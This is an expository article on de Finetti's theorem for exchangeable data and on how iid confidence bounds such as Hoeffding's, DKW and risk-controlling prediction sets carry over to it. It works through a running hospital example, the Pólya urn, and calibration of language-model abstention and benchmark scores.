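# De Finetti's theorem and confidence bounds for exchangeable data

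## Exchangeable losses and the three averages a bound can describe

De Finetti's theorem is a result in probability theory about exchangeable observations, meaning observations whose order carries no information. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved it in the late 1920s for yes-or-no events, and others later extended it to observations of almost any kind. Bayesian statisticians regard it as part of the foundation of their subject. In practice, it also helps settle how far textbook formulas for margins of error apply to exchangeable data. Most of these formulas assume independent draws from one fixed distribution, but much real data meets only the weaker condition of exchangeability. Whether a formula still applies depends on which average the margin of error is supposed to surround. With exchangeable data, "the average error" can mean three different things, two of which coincide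 when the draws are independent.

### Losses and their order

A loss is a number that measures how bad a prediction was. The simplest loss is 0 when the prediction is right and 1 when it is wrong, so the average of many such losses is an error rate. Other losses can take values in between, such as the fraction of a patient's tumours that a scan-reading program misses. Every loss here lies between 0 and 1.

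Losses usually come in two groups. Calibration losses are those already observed on cases with known answers, and they are used to compute a bound or set a threshold. Test losses come later, and the bound or threshold is meant to apply to them. Gu, Partovi Nia and colleagues (2026) used a typical arrangement in *Pause and Reflect*. They had language models answer each question 16 times and take a weighted vote, and they wanted a rule for when the system should decline to answer. For each pairing of model and dataset, they set the threshold on 200 questions and tested it on another 1,100.

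Losses are iid (independent and identically distributed) when each is drawn from the same fixed distribution and no draw depends on any other, as with repeated throws of one die. Losses are exchangeable when their joint distribution, the probability of every combination of values, stays the same however they are reordered. With 0/1 losses, for example, right-wrong-wrong has the same probability as wrong-right-wrong and wrong-wrong-right, because the probability of a sequence of a given length depends only on how many errors it contains. An infinite sequence is infinitely exchangeable when every finite stretch of it is exchangeable.

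Iid losses are always exchangeable, as *A Tutorial on Conformal Prediction* (Shafer and Vovk, 2008) proves. Under independence, the probability of a sequence is the product Q(x₁) · Q(x₂) · … · Q(xₙ), with the same distribution Q in every factor, and reordering the factors doesn't change the product.

Exchangeable variables need not be independent. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024) give a counterexample in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* with two 0/1 variables, where (0,0) and (1,1) each have probability 1/8 and (0,1) and (1,0) each have probability 3/8. Swapping the variables leaves these probabilities unchanged, so the variables are exchangeable. But each variable equals 1 with probability 1/2, so if they were independent, every pair would have probability 1/4. If the first variable is 1, the second is less likely to be 1, as when cards are dealt without replacement.

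Exchangeable variables can also be positively dependent, and the easiest way to produce such dependence is to average several iid distributions. Shafer and Vovk's tutorial has an example that amounts to two bent coins, one landing heads 90% of the time and the other 10%. If we pick a coin at random and toss it twice, two heads have probability 0.41 (the average of 0.81 and 0.01), two tails also have probability 0.41, and each mixed result has probability 0.09. The order still carries no information, but the two tosses tend to agree. Averaging iid distributions always preserves exchangeability but usually destroys independence.

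### Hoeffding's bound for iid losses

Suppose that n calibration losses are iid with expected value μ, and write X̄ for their average. How far from μ is X̄ likely to fall? Hoeffding (1994), in *Probability Inequalities for sums of Bounded Random Variables* (a reprint of an article from 1963), bounded that probability using nothing about the losses except independence and the endpoints of their ranges. In the version on MathWorld's *Hoeffding Inequality* page, the bound concerns a sum of independent variables, the i-th of which lies between aᵢ and bᵢ. The probability that the sum strays from its expectation by s or more is at most 2exp(−2s²/Σ(bᵢ−aᵢ)²). For losses in [0,1] every range has length 1, and a deviation of t in the average is a deviation of s = nt in the sum, so the bound becomes

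P(|X̄ − μ| ≥ t) ≤ 2exp(−2nt²) for every t > 0.

The proof is short and uses independence in one step. For any positive λ, the average exceeds μ by t or more exactly when exp(λΣ(Xᵢ − μ)) is at least exp(λnt). Markov's inequality limits how often a nonnegative quantity can be much larger than its expectation. Here it implies that the probability is at most exp(−λnt) times the expectation of exp(λΣ(Xᵢ − μ)). This exponential is a product of n exponentials, one for each loss, and when the losses are independent, the expectation of the product equals the product of the expectations. Each of those expectations is at most exp(λ²/8) when the loss lies in [0,1]. The probability is therefore at most exp(nλ²/8 − λnt), which is smallest at λ = 4t, where it equals exp(−2nt²). The same argument bounds the probability that the average falls below μ by t or more, and adding the two bounds gives the factor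 of 2. When losses depend on one another, the expectation of the product need not equal the product of the expectations, so this proof does not apply.

Setting the right-hand side equal to 0.05 and solving for t gives the half-width of a 95% interval, t = √(ln 40 / 2n). At n = 1,000 this is 0.043, so the interval is X̄ plus or minus 4.3 percentage points. The half-width is 13.6 points at n = 100 and 1.4 at n = 10,000; halving it takes four times as much data. For an error rate at n = 1,000, the bell-curve formula gives a narrower interval, with a half-width of at most 3.1 points, but that formula is an approximation, whereas Hoeffding's inequality holds at every sample size and for every distribution on [0,1]. Where the losses vary little, Bernstein's inequality can give a narrower interval than Hoeffding's. *Hoeffding and Bernstein inequalities for weighted sums of exchangeable random variables*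 (Barber, 2024) covers both.

The 95% is the interval's stated coverage. Coverage is the probability, before anyone sees the data, that an interval will contain its target. It is therefore a property of the procedure for computing intervals, and what it implies about one interval already computed is a separate question.

### One hospital of unknown type

For example, a diagnostic tool might err on 5% of patients at half of all hospitals and on 35% at the other half. Somebody picks a hospital at random without learning its type. Staff there run the tool on 1,000 patients whose true diagnoses they know, which gives the calibration losses. They then use it on the next 1,000 patients at the same hospital, which gives the test losses. Within a hospital, errors are independent across patients and occur at that hospital's rate.

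The 2,000 losses are exchangeable. Any particular sequence with k errors has probability 0.05ᵏ · 0.95²⁰⁰⁰⁻ᵏ at a 5% hospital and 0.35ᵏ · 0.65²⁰⁰⁰⁻ᵏ at a 35% hospital. For someone who does not know the hospital's type, the probability is the average of these two numbers, which does not depend on the positions of the errors.

But the losses are not independent. Each patient has a 20% chance of a wrong diagnosis, the average of 5% and 35%. If the losses were independent, two given patients would both get wrong diagnoses with probability 0.2², or 4%. The true probability is the average of 0.05² and 0.35², or 6.25%. An error on the first patient raises the probability of an error on the second from 20% to about 31%, and a correct diagnosis lowers it to about 17%.

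No patient's diagnosis influences another's, but the first error is evidence about the hospital. It raises the odds that this is one of the 35% hospitals from even to seven to one, and the hospital's type affects the chance of error for every patient. Fortini and Petrone (2024), in *Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian statistics*, make this point with an urn that holds an unknown mixture of white and coloured balls. The mixture is fixed, and the draws are dependent only in the probability assessment of someone who does not know it, because each ball gives that person information about the rest. The same is true of a hospital whose type is fixed but unknown.

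If the calibration patients came from one hospital and the test patients from another, two calibration losses would tend to be more alike than a calibration loss and a test loss. Reordering the full list would then change its joint distribution, so the losses would not be exchangeable. *Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction* (Mallick, Tchetgen Tchetgen and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem, and patients at different hospitals are one of its standard cases. It treats hospitals as exchangeable with one another, and patients as exchangeable only within a hospital.

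The staff could not tell from the calibration data whether the losses were iid or only exchangeable. Losses are iid given the hospital, so the record of a thousand patients at a 35% hospital looks exactly like a thousand iid losses with an error rate of 35%. Vovk (2025) gives a general argument for infinite sequences in *Randomness, exchangeability, and conformal prediction*. A statistical test rejects an assumption when the data land in a region that is improbable under every distribution the assumption allows. A region that is improbable under every iid distribution is also improbable under every average of iid distributions, so any test that rejects iid also rejects exchangeability. Vovk concludes that the two assumptions are the same for infinite sequences but far from the same for finite ones.

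Barber, by contrast, calls iid a strictly stronger condition. The two statements are compatible because we cannot distinguish the assumptions using data from one hospital, but they have different implications for the hospitals nobody visited. This difference becomes clear when we specify which quantity the interval is meant to cover.

### Three targets for one interval

The staff now have X̄, the error rate among their 1,000 calibration patients, and they attach plus or minus 4.3 points to it. They might want this interval to contain any one of three averages.

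One average is the latent mean, μ(Θ), which is the error rate the tool would have over an endless supply of this hospital's patients. It is either 5% or 35%. Θ is the latent distribution, which in this example is the distribution of losses at the hospital somebody happened to pick. De Finetti's theorem guarantees that every infinitely exchangeable sequence has a latent distribution, even when no hospital or other visible cause supplies it. The head of radiology, who must decide whether to keep the tool, wants to know the latent mean.

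A regulator considering the tool for general use is instead interested in the expected loss for a patient at a hospital not yet chosen. This is the marginal mean, μ, the average of the latent means weighted by their probabilities. The probability distribution that gives these weights is called the mixing measure, ρ. In the example, μ is ½ · 5% + ½ · 35% = 20%, although no hospital has an error rate of 20%. Mallick and colleagues face a similar choice in prediction, where one method forecasts for a group not sampled before and another for a group that has already contributed a few observations.

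The error rate among the next 1,000 patients is a batch mean, the average loss over a specified finite set of cases. This is the average that matters to anyone accountable for those particular diagnoses. It is close to the latent mean but not equal to it. Among 1,000 patients, the expected number of errors is 50 at a 5% hospital, give or take about 7, and 350 at a 35% hospital, give or take about 15. The gap can be large in small batches. At a 5% hospital, a batch of 20 patients has no errors more than a third of the time.

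A batch can also include the calibration cases. In *Bounded Difference Concentration for Infinitely Exchangeable Sequences with Applications to AI*, Lin, Frei and de la Peña (2026) study language models on MMLU, a large benchmark of questions from many academic and professional subjects. They ask how well a random subset of the items predicts a model's score on the full set, which is a batch mean. They also ask how reliable the full score itself is, given that a model's results on related items tend to rise and fall together. The two questions are separate because the uncertainty depends on which quantity one is estimating. They note that common practice is to treat benchmark items as independent trials, which they consider implausible for a benchmark built from many subjects.

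The marginal mean is fixed from the start, the latent mean is fixed once the hospital is chosen, and the batch mean is fixed only when all 1,000 patients have a diagnosis. Coverage for the latent mean or the batch mean therefore has to account for chance in the target as well as in the interval.

Lin and colleagues also give a way to measure how far a sequence is from iid. For infinitely exchangeable losses, the covariance between any two equals the variance of the latent mean. Here the latent mean is always 15 points from 20%, so both equal 0.15², or 0.0225. This agrees with the earlier figures, since 6.25% less 4% is 2.25%. If every hospital had the same error rate, both would be zero.

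Sampling each patient from a freshly chosen hospital would have the same effect. Every patient still faces a 20% chance of a wrong diagnosis, but the results are now independent of each other, so the losses are iid. The latent distribution is then the same on every occasion and has a mean of 20%, so the latent mean equals the marginal mean. *Hoeffding-Type Concentration Bounds for Exchangeable Random Variables* (Gottschling and Caprio, 2026) describes the iid case as a mixing measure concentrated on a single distribution. A textbook that assumes iid data therefore doesn't need to distinguish the two when it calls μ the mean. The batch mean usually still differs from them, since 1,000 iid losses seldom average exactly 20%.

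This ambiguity arises in work with calibration data. Gu and colleagues' threshold rule needs only exchangeable calibration data, but their error bound for the accuracy they predict assumes iid data. In an appendix, they ask whether the bound carries over to exchangeable data and conclude that it does only in part, depending on the target. The hospital staff face the same problem. They computed X̄ plus or minus 4.3 points from losses that are exchangeable but dependent, using a formula whose proof requires independence. For which average does the interval keep its 95% coverage: this hospital's error rate, the 20% average over hospitals, or the error rate among the next 1,000 patients?

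## How de Finetti's theorem yields a latent distribution

In the hospital example, we knew where the latent distribution came from, because somebody picked a hospital and its type fixed the error rate. Usually we aren't given such a process, and we may know only that the order of the losses carries no information. De Finetti showed that an infinite sequence of such losses has exactly the probabilities it would have if somebody had first drawn a distribution at random and then drawn every loss independently from it.

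De Finetti presented the result at the International Congress of Mathematicians in Bologna in 1928. Alvarez-Melis and Broderick (2015) translated his paper into English in *A translation of "The characteristic function of a random phenomenon"*. De Finetti called a repeatable phenomenon "random" (the word "exchangeable" came later) when all sequences of n trials with the same number of successes are equally probable. Coin tosses and roulette meet this definition, but a marksman's shots do not, because he improves with practice and then tires. Wet and dry days also fail to meet it, because rain comes in spells. Similarly, a diagnostic tool's errors are not exchangeable if the staff get better at using it over the first few hundred patients.

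### The theorem for 0/1 losses

Let X₁, X₂, … be an infinitely exchangeable sequence of zeros and ones. Then there is exactly one probability distribution ρ on the interval from 0 to 1 such that, for every n and every sequence x₁, …, xₙ containing k ones,

P(X₁ = x₁, …, Xₙ = xₙ) = ∫ θᵏ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ ρ(dθ).

The expression θᵏ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ is the probability of the sequence when the losses are independent and each equals 1 with probability θ. The integral averages this probability over θ, with weights given by the mixing measure ρ. For the hospitals, ρ puts weight ½ on each of θ = 0.05 and θ = 0.35, so the integral is the average of two numbers. In other cases, ρ spreads its weight over a range of error rates.

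The same ρ works for every n, so under infinite exchangeability one distribution on the unit interval determines the probability of every finite sequence of losses. Without exchangeability, describing the first 20 losses would require assigning probabilities to about a million sequences, and describing the first 21 would require twice as many.

### The theorem for other observations

When losses can take values between 0 and 1, an error rate no longer describes their distribution, so ρ has to be a probability law over entire distributions. Write p for the law of the whole infinite sequence, A for any event concerning it, and q^∞ for the law of an endless series of independent draws from a distribution q. Gottschling and Caprio state the theorem in this form: p is exchangeable if and only if there is a unique ρ with

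p(A) = ∫ q^∞(A) ρ(dq) for every event A.

The entry *de Finetti's theorem* in nLab, an online mathematics encyclopedia, gives the formula for events about only the first n losses. The probability that X₁ lies in A₁, X₂ in A₂ and so on up to Xₙ in Aₙ is the average over q of the product q(A₁) · … · q(Aₙ). The probabilities multiply because the losses are independent given q.

The latent distribution Θ is a random distribution with law ρ. Other names are common. For example, *Computable de Finetti measures* (2009) uses "directing random measure" for Θ and "de Finetti measure" or "mixing measure" for ρ. For 0/1 losses, the error rate determines the whole distribution, so we can treat Θ as a number between 0 and 1.

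This version of the theorem requires the observations to take values in a standard Borel space, which is a space whose measurable sets match those of some Borel subset of the real line. Finite sets and ordinary n-dimensional space qualify, as does the interval [0,1], so the theorem applies to losses in that interval. De Finetti extended the result from 0/1 variables to real-valued ones in 1937 (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2023, *De Finetti's theorem and related results for infinite weighted exchangeable sequences*). Hewitt and Savage (1955), in *Symmetric measures on Cartesian products*, extended it to much more abstract spaces, so many authors call it the de Finetti–Hewitt–Savage theorem. According to Vovk (2026), in *Exchangeability and randomness for infinite and finite sequences*, Hewitt and Savage knew of no space of importance in applied science that was not Borel. Dubins and Freedman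 showed in 1979 that some restriction is necessary by constructing an exchangeable sequence, in a space that is not standard Borel, that is not a mixture of iid sequences.

### Proof for 0/1 losses

De Finetti's first proof used characteristic functions, a kind of Fourier transform of a distribution. Mundici (2021), in *De Finetti for mathematics undergraduates*, notes that de Finetti abandoned them in his later papers on the subject. The proof below needs little more than counting. It follows McGill University's course notes, *The de Finetti Representation Theorem* (2023), except that it uses moments to prove uniqueness.

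**Condition on the total.** Fix a sequence of length n with k ones, and look at a longer stretch of N losses. Suppose we learn that this stretch contains s ones but not where they are. By exchangeability, every arrangement of s ones among N places is equally likely. The first n losses are therefore like n balls drawn without replacement from an urn that holds s balls marked 1 and N − s balls marked 0. The probability of drawing our particular sequence is

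[s(s−1)…(s−k+1)] · [(N−s)(N−s−1)…(N−s−(n−k)+1)] / [N(N−1)…(N−n+1)],

with k factors in the first bracket, n − k in the second and n in the denominator. The unconditional probability is the average of this expression over s, weighted by the probability of each total.

So far the argument works for any exchangeable sequence of length N, whether or not it extends to a longer exchangeable sequence. Tang (2023) notes in *Finite and infinite weighted exchangeable sequences* that a finite exchangeable sequence is always a mixture of draws without replacement. It need not be a mixture of independent draws, which is why the theorem fails for finite sequences.

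When the urn is large, removing a few balls hardly changes its composition, so drawing without replacement is almost the same as drawing with replacement. If 20% of the balls are ones, the probability that the first three draws without replacement are all ones is (4 · 3 · 2)/(20 · 19 · 18), or 0.35%, with 20 balls. It rises to 0.75% with 200 balls and 0.795% with 2,000. With replacement, it is 0.2³, or 0.8%.

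In general, if r = s/N is the fraction of ones in the urn, the expression above approaches rᵏ(1 − r)ⁿ⁻ᵏ as N grows. Because r may change with N, the approximation has to hold for all fractions at once, and most of Mundici's proof establishes this. Tang uses a bound that proves it quickly. Whatever the urn contains, the probability of any event differs by at most n(n−1)/(2N) between drawing n balls with replacement and drawing them without.

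Let ρ_N be the distribution of the fraction of ones among the first N losses. By the previous step, the difference between the probability of our sequence and ∫ rᵏ(1 − r)ⁿ⁻ᵏ ρ_N(dr) shrinks to zero as N grows. By Helly's theorem, some subsequence of the distributions ρ_N converges to a probability distribution ρ on [0,1]. The probability of our sequence doesn't depend on N, and rᵏ(1 − r)ⁿ⁻ᵏ is a continuous function of r, so in the limit the probability equals ∫ θᵏ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ ρ(dθ). The definition of ρ doesn't depend on n or on the particular sequence, so the same ρ works for all of them.

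**Show that ρ is unique.** Take a sequence consisting of m ones. The formula then gives

P(X₁ = 1, …, X_m = 1) = ∫ θᵐ ρ(dθ).

The right-hand side is the m-th moment of ρ, the average of θᵐ. The law of the losses therefore fixes every moment of ρ. On a bounded interval, the moments determine the distribution because polynomials can approximate any continuous function there, so only one ρ can satisfy the theorem. Every convergent subsequence of ρ_N must therefore have the limit ρ, so the full sequence converges to ρ.

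De Finetti's 1928 paper contains this relation between moments and runs of successes, and Kirsch (2018) bases his proof on it in *An elementary proof of de Finetti's Theorem*. He expands the m-th power of the average of N losses into Nᵐ products of m losses each. By exchangeability, all products of m different losses have the same expectation, and the share of products that repeat a loss vanishes as N grows. The m-th moment of the average therefore tends to the probability that the first m losses all equal 1.

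When observations can take more than two values, the list of the first N values replaces the urn of zeros and ones. Barber and colleagues show that if we know the list but not the order, each observation is a random pick from it. Instead of the limit of the fraction of ones, we then take the limit of the empirical distribution, which gives each of the N observed values weight 1/N.

### The Pólya urn

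Pólya's urn starts with one red and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back, adds another ball of the same colour, and repeats this without end. This process has no hidden error rate. Let Xᵢ equal 1 if the i-th draw is red and 0 if it is black.

Each draw changes the urn, so the draws are clearly dependent. They are also exchangeable. Red-red-black has probability ½ · ⅔ · ¼, or 1/12. Red-black-red has probability ½ · ⅓ · ½, which is again 1/12, and so does black-red-red. For a general sequence of n draws with k reds, the number of balls in the urn runs through 2, 3, …, n+1, and these numbers are the denominators. The first red draw has one red ball to choose from, the second has two, and the k-th has k, wherever in the sequence these draws occur. The black draws likewise contribute 1, 2, …, n−k. The probability of the sequence is therefore

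k!(n−k)!/(n+1)!

It depends on k but not on the order of the colours, so the theorem applies and there must be a mixing measure.

We can find the latent distribution by counting sequences. There are n!/(k!(n−k)!) ways to place k reds among n draws, and multiplying this by the probability of each sequence gives a probability of 1/(n+1) for drawing k reds. After ten draws, for example, each number of reds from zero to ten has probability 1/11. The fraction of reds after n draws is equally likely to be 0, 1/n, 2/n and so on up to 1. As n grows, this distribution approaches the uniform distribution on [0,1], so ρ is uniform.

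The first m draws are all red with probability m!/(m+1)! = 1/(m+1), which is also the average of θᵐ when θ is uniform on [0, 1]. By Kirsch's argument, the uniform distribution is therefore the only possible latent distribution.

The urn therefore has the same probabilities as a different procedure, in which someone picks a number θ uniformly between 0 and 1, makes a coin that lands heads with probability θ, and tosses it forever. De Finetti worked out the uniform case in 1928 and found that after r successes and s failures, the next trial succeeds with probability (r+1)/(r+s+2), a formula usually called Laplace's rule of succession. For the urn, the formula follows from counting the balls, since after r red and s black draws, r+1 of the r+s+2 balls are red. De Finetti complained that people often used the formula "and even abused" it, because it is exact only when ρ is uniform. It would be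 wrong for the hospitals, since after one error it gives a ⅔ chance of another, when the true figure is about 31%.

Two draws from the urn are positively correlated. The first two are both red with probability ½ · ⅔ = ⅓. If they were independent, the probability would be ¼. The difference, 1/12, is the covariance of the indicators for red on the two draws, and it is also the variance of a uniform variable on [0,1].

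### Covariance and the running average

The two numbers agree because, as with the hospitals, the covariance between two losses equals the variance of the latent mean. To see why, take any two different losses Xᵢ and Xⱼ from an infinitely exchangeable sequence. Given Θ, they are independent and each has expectation μ(Θ), the latent mean, so their product has conditional expectation μ(Θ)². Averaging over Θ gives E[XᵢXⱼ] = E[μ(Θ)²]. Each loss on its own has expectation E[μ(Θ)], the marginal mean μ. Therefore

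Cov(Xᵢ, Xⱼ) = E[μ(Θ)²] − (E[μ(Θ)])² = Var(μ(Θ)) ≥ 0.

Losses in an infinitely exchangeable sequence therefore cannot be negatively correlated. The pair in the first section that behaved like cards dealt without replacement has covariance ⅛ − ¼ = −⅛, so it cannot begin an infinitely exchangeable sequence.

Zero covariance means that the latent mean is constant. For 0/1 losses, the latent distribution is then constant too, and the sequence is iid. For other losses, the latent distribution can still vary. Suppose that at half of all hospitals every patient's loss is 0.2, while at the other half it is 1 with probability 0.2 and 0 otherwise. The latent mean is 0.2 at every hospital, so the covariance is zero. Yet the losses are dependent, because if the first is 0.2, all later ones are too.

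Given Θ, the losses are iid, so by the law of large numbers their average X̄ₙ converges to μ(Θ) with probability 1 as n grows. This holds for every value of Θ, so Gottschling and Caprio average over ρ to conclude that X̄ₙ also converges with probability 1 in the exchangeable sequence. Its limit is the latent mean μ(Θ), which is random, so the average may settle at a different value each time a sequence is drawn. They illustrate this by drawing an error rate uniformly between 0.3 and 0.7 and then simulating losses at that rate. In ten repetitions, the running averages approached different values in that range.

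The variance of the average shows the same thing:

Var(X̄ₙ) = Var(μ(Θ)) + E[Var(X₁ | Θ)]/n.

The second term measures the scatter of losses around their latent mean, and more data reduces it. The first term doesn't depend on n. For the Pólya urn, the formula gives 1/12 + 1/(6n), so the fraction of reds is more variable than a number picked uniformly from [0,1], however many draws there are. For the hospitals, it gives 0.0225 + 0.1375/n. With 1,000 patients, the first term corresponds to a standard deviation of 15 percentage points and the second to about 1.2.

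An endless sequence would reveal the whole latent distribution Θ, including its mean. As Barber and colleagues point out, the law of large numbers applies to the fraction of observations in any given set, so the empirical distribution converges to Θ. McGill University's notes accordingly treat a statistical parameter as a limit of observable quantities. In the hospital example, the error rate is the long-run fraction of wrong diagnoses, and we can define it without mentioning hospital types.

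### Observations that differ in a known way

Exchangeability treats all observations alike, but sometimes they differ in a way that we know. Suppose that, relative to younger patients, those over 70 are twice as common among the test cases as among the calibration cases, and that nothing else has changed. The data are then no longer exchangeable, though they would be if we could correct for age. Barber and colleagues study such weighted exchangeable sequences. Their joint density has the form

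λ₁(x₁) · … · λₙ(xₙ) · g(x₁, …, xₙ),

where g stays the same when its arguments change places and each λᵢ is a known weight function. Here an observation x would record a patient's age along with the loss. The weight would be 1 for every calibration patient, and for test patients it would be 2 above the age of 70 and 1 below.

The natural counterpart of de Finetti's theorem would represent the data as independent draws from a random distribution, reweighted by λᵢ for the i-th observation. This representation does not always exist. Barber and colleagues give the example of 0/1 variables in which a 1 has weight 2⁻ⁱ at position i and a 0 always has weight 1. A sequence with exactly one 1, at position i with probability 2⁻ⁱ, is weighted exchangeable for these weights. But it is not a mixture of independent draws, because those could produce two 1s or none. The representation fails here because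 the weights become increasingly unequal. It exists if the ratios of the smallest weight to the largest at each position add up to infinity, and for 0/1 variables this condition is also necessary. In the hospital example no ratio falls below ½, so the sum is infinite and the weighted theorem holds.

### What the theorem leaves open

De Finetti's theorem guarantees that ρ exists but does not identify it. The proof constructs ρ from the law of the entire sequence, which exchangeability alone does not specify. Knowing the distribution of a single loss is not enough either. Suppose each loss is 0 or 1 with probability ½. The losses could be independent, in which case ρ puts all its weight on ½. They could come from a Pólya urn, in which case ρ is uniform. Or, in an example from Gottschling and Caprio, they could all be copies of one fair coin toss, in which case ρ puts weight ½ on 0 and ½ on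 1. The covariance between two losses is 0 in the first case, 1/12 in the second and ¼ in the third.

Collecting more losses from the same sequence does not solve this problem. Even from an endless record at one hospital, we would learn only that hospital's Θ, a single draw from ρ. To learn how error rates vary between hospitals, we would need data from many of them.

As data from a hospital accumulate, ρ matters less for predictions about that hospital. De Finetti proved in 1928 that if a long series of trials has success frequency f, the probabilities for later trials approach those of independent trials with success probability f. He required only that ρ give some weight to every neighbourhood of f. Two people who start with different mixing measures will therefore eventually make nearly the same predictions for the next patients at this hospital, provided that neither has ruled out the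 error rate they observe, though they may still disagree about other hospitals.

The theorem also leaves open whether anything in the world corresponds to Θ before the data arrive. In the coin version of the urn, someone chooses θ in advance and the tosses don't change it. The urn itself always starts with one red and one black ball, and each draw makes later draws of the same colour more likely. The draws determine the long-run fraction of reds, and nothing inside the urn fixes it beforehand. Yet any given sequence of colours has the same probability under both procedures, so we could not tell from any record of colours, however long, which one produced it. Statisticians disagree about whether Θ is ever more than a convenient way to describe such probabilities. The mathematics is the same either way, so anything that holds with 95% probability for the losses from a randomly chosen coin also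 holds with 95% probability for the draws from the urn.

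## Applying an iid bound conditionally on the latent distribution

Given the hospital, its patients' losses are iid. A 95% interval that is valid for iid losses therefore covers the hospital's error rate at least 95% of the time, whether that rate is 5% or 35%. So it also covers the error rate of a randomly picked hospital at least 95% of the time. De Finetti's theorem extends this argument to every infinitely exchangeable sequence, including the draws from Pólya's urn, where nobody picks an error rate in advance.

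### The transfer result

Write qⁿ for the law of n independent draws from a distribution q. Let T(q) be the feature of q that we want to know, such as its mean, and let C be a set that we compute from n losses, such as X̄ plus or minus 4.3 points. Suppose that C has the stated coverage for iid losses, whatever their distribution:

qⁿ(T(q) ∈ C) ≥ 1 − δ for every q.

If the losses are instead infinitely exchangeable with latent distribution Θ, then

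P(T(Θ) ∈ C) ≥ 1 − δ.

The proof takes one line. Given Θ = q, the losses are n independent draws from q, so C contains T(Θ) with conditional probability qⁿ(T(q) ∈ C). Averaging over q with the weights of the mixing measure ρ gives

P(T(Θ) ∈ C) = ∫ qⁿ(T(q) ∈ C) ρ(dq) ≥ ∫ (1 − δ) ρ(dq) = 1 − δ.

The inequality holds for each q inside the integral, before averaging, so coverage is at least 1 − δ given almost every value of Θ (all values except perhaps a set to which ρ gives probability zero). This is stronger than 95% coverage on average, which an interval could achieve with 100% coverage at half the hospitals and 90% at the rest. The staff's interval covers the true rate about 99.6% of the time at a 35% hospital and almost always at a 5% hospital, because Hoeffding's inequality is conservative. We don't have to widen the interval to allow for the dependence between losses.

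In the urn, T(Θ) could be the long-run fraction of reds, which exists only as a limit of the draws. The result still makes sense because that limit is a function of the infinite sequence. Gottschling and Caprio prove their version by defining the limit directly from the sequence and noting that, for independent draws from q, it equals the mean of q with probability 1.

The transfer result also follows from the principle behind Vovk's argument about statistical tests: an event with probability at most δ under every iid law also has probability at most δ under every mixture of them. Here the event is that C misses its target. Vovk also shows that a nonnegative statistic with expectation at most 1 under every iid law has expectation at most 1 under every exchangeable law. For 0/1 data, *Testing exchangeability* (2021) extends the principle to sequential tests, which let users check the data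 after every observation and stop whenever they like. If such a test limits false alarms to 5% for iid data, it also limits them to 5% for exchangeable data, so hospital staff could check it after each patient.

Conditioning on Θ is essential to the argument. A common way to prove bounds like Hoeffding's is to reveal the losses one at a time and track how the expected value of the final average changes. When losses are independent, revealing one of 1,000 losses can change that expectation by at most 0.1 percentage points. Lin and colleagues point out that under exchangeability each loss is also evidence about Θ, so it changes the expectation of every loss not yet seen. In the hospital example, an error on the first patient raises the expected average from 20% to about 31%. Given Θ, a revealed loss no longer changes the expectation of the others, so the usual proof works.

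### Bounds on averages and on whole distributions

For Hoeffding's inequality, T(q) is the mean of q, and the transfer result gives

P(|X̄ − μ(Θ)| ≥ t) ≤ 2exp(−2nt²) for every t > 0.

The staff's interval of plus or minus 4.3 points therefore has at least 95% coverage for their own hospital's error rate. If they need only an upper limit, they can use the one-sided inequality and add 3.9 points to X̄.

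The same argument applies to other statistics. McDiarmid's inequality, which Lin and colleagues use, generalises Hoeffding's to any function f of the data whose value changes by at most cᵢ when the i-th observation changes. Given Θ, the observations are independent and the constants cᵢ are unchanged, so f differs from its conditional expectation by t or more with probability at most 2exp(−2t²/Σcᵢ²). Suppose that f counts the different kinds of mistake in 1,000 patient records. Changing one record changes the count by at most 1, so with 95% probability the count is within 43 of its expected value for 1,000 patients at that hospital.

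The target can also be an entire distribution. The distribution function F(x) is the probability that a loss is at most x, and its empirical version Fₙ(x) is the fraction of observed losses that are at most x. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, with the constant that Massart established in 1990, bounds the largest gap between the two curves for iid data:

P(supₓ |Fₙ(x) − F(x)| > ε) ≤ 2exp(−2nε²).

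*A short proof of the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz–Massart inequality* (2024) derives the inequality in its title from Doob's maximal inequality, which limits how high a martingale (the running fortune in a fair game) is likely to climb. The derived inequality has the same right-hand side as Hoeffding's, so with 1,000 losses the whole curve Fₙ is within 0.043 of F with 95% probability. For losses in [0,1], the mean is the area above the distribution function, so X̄ is then also within 0.043 of the mean of F.

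The inequality holds for every distribution, so for exchangeable losses the band covers the distribution function of Θ. If each loss is the fraction of a patient's tumours that a program misses, hospital staff can use the band to bound how often the program misses more than a tenth, more than half, or more than any other fraction of them. With 95% probability, all these bounds are correct simultaneously for their hospital.

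### Choosing a setting with calibration data

Calibration data can also help to decide how a system should operate. Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2021), in *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets*, consider a model that returns a set of possible answers instead of a single one. A setting λ controls the size of the sets, and larger sets never have a larger loss. The risk R(λ) is the expected loss at that setting. The user chooses a tolerance α and an error probability δ, and wants a setting λ̂ with

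P(R(λ̂) ≤ α) ≥ 1 − δ.

The method computes an upper confidence bound for the risk at each setting λ. It then chooses the smallest λ for which the bound is below α at that setting and every larger one. With Hoeffding's inequality, the method makes the sets just large enough that the average calibration loss is below α − √(ln(1/δ)/2n). For a tolerance α of 10%, an error probability δ of 10% and 1,000 calibration cases, the average has to be below 6.6%.

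A bound that holds at each setting separately is enough, even though the data determine λ̂. Suppose the risk at λ̂ exceeds α. Risk falls as the sets grow, so λ̂ must lie below the setting λ* at which the true risk equals α. By the selection rule, the upper bound at λ* was then less than α, and so below the true risk. The bound fails in this way at that one setting with probability at most δ. In one experiment, Bates and colleagues used 4,000 images to calibrate a model that lists the objects in a photograph, with a target of missing at most 10% of the objects on average. The model met the target on another 1,000 images.

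Some risks, such as the false discovery rate (the expected fraction of wrong labels among those the model returns), don't fall steadily as λ increases. *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) handles these risks by testing a finite list of settings of λ. For each setting, the null hypothesis is that the risk exceeds α, and a concentration inequality gives a p-value. A correction for multiple testing keeps the probability of even one false rejection at or below δ. The simplest is Bonferroni's, which rejects a hypothesis only if its p-value is at most δ divided by the number of settings. With probability at least 1 − δ, every setting whose null hypothesis is rejected has a risk of at most α. The user can then choose any of these settings, even by looking at the same data again.

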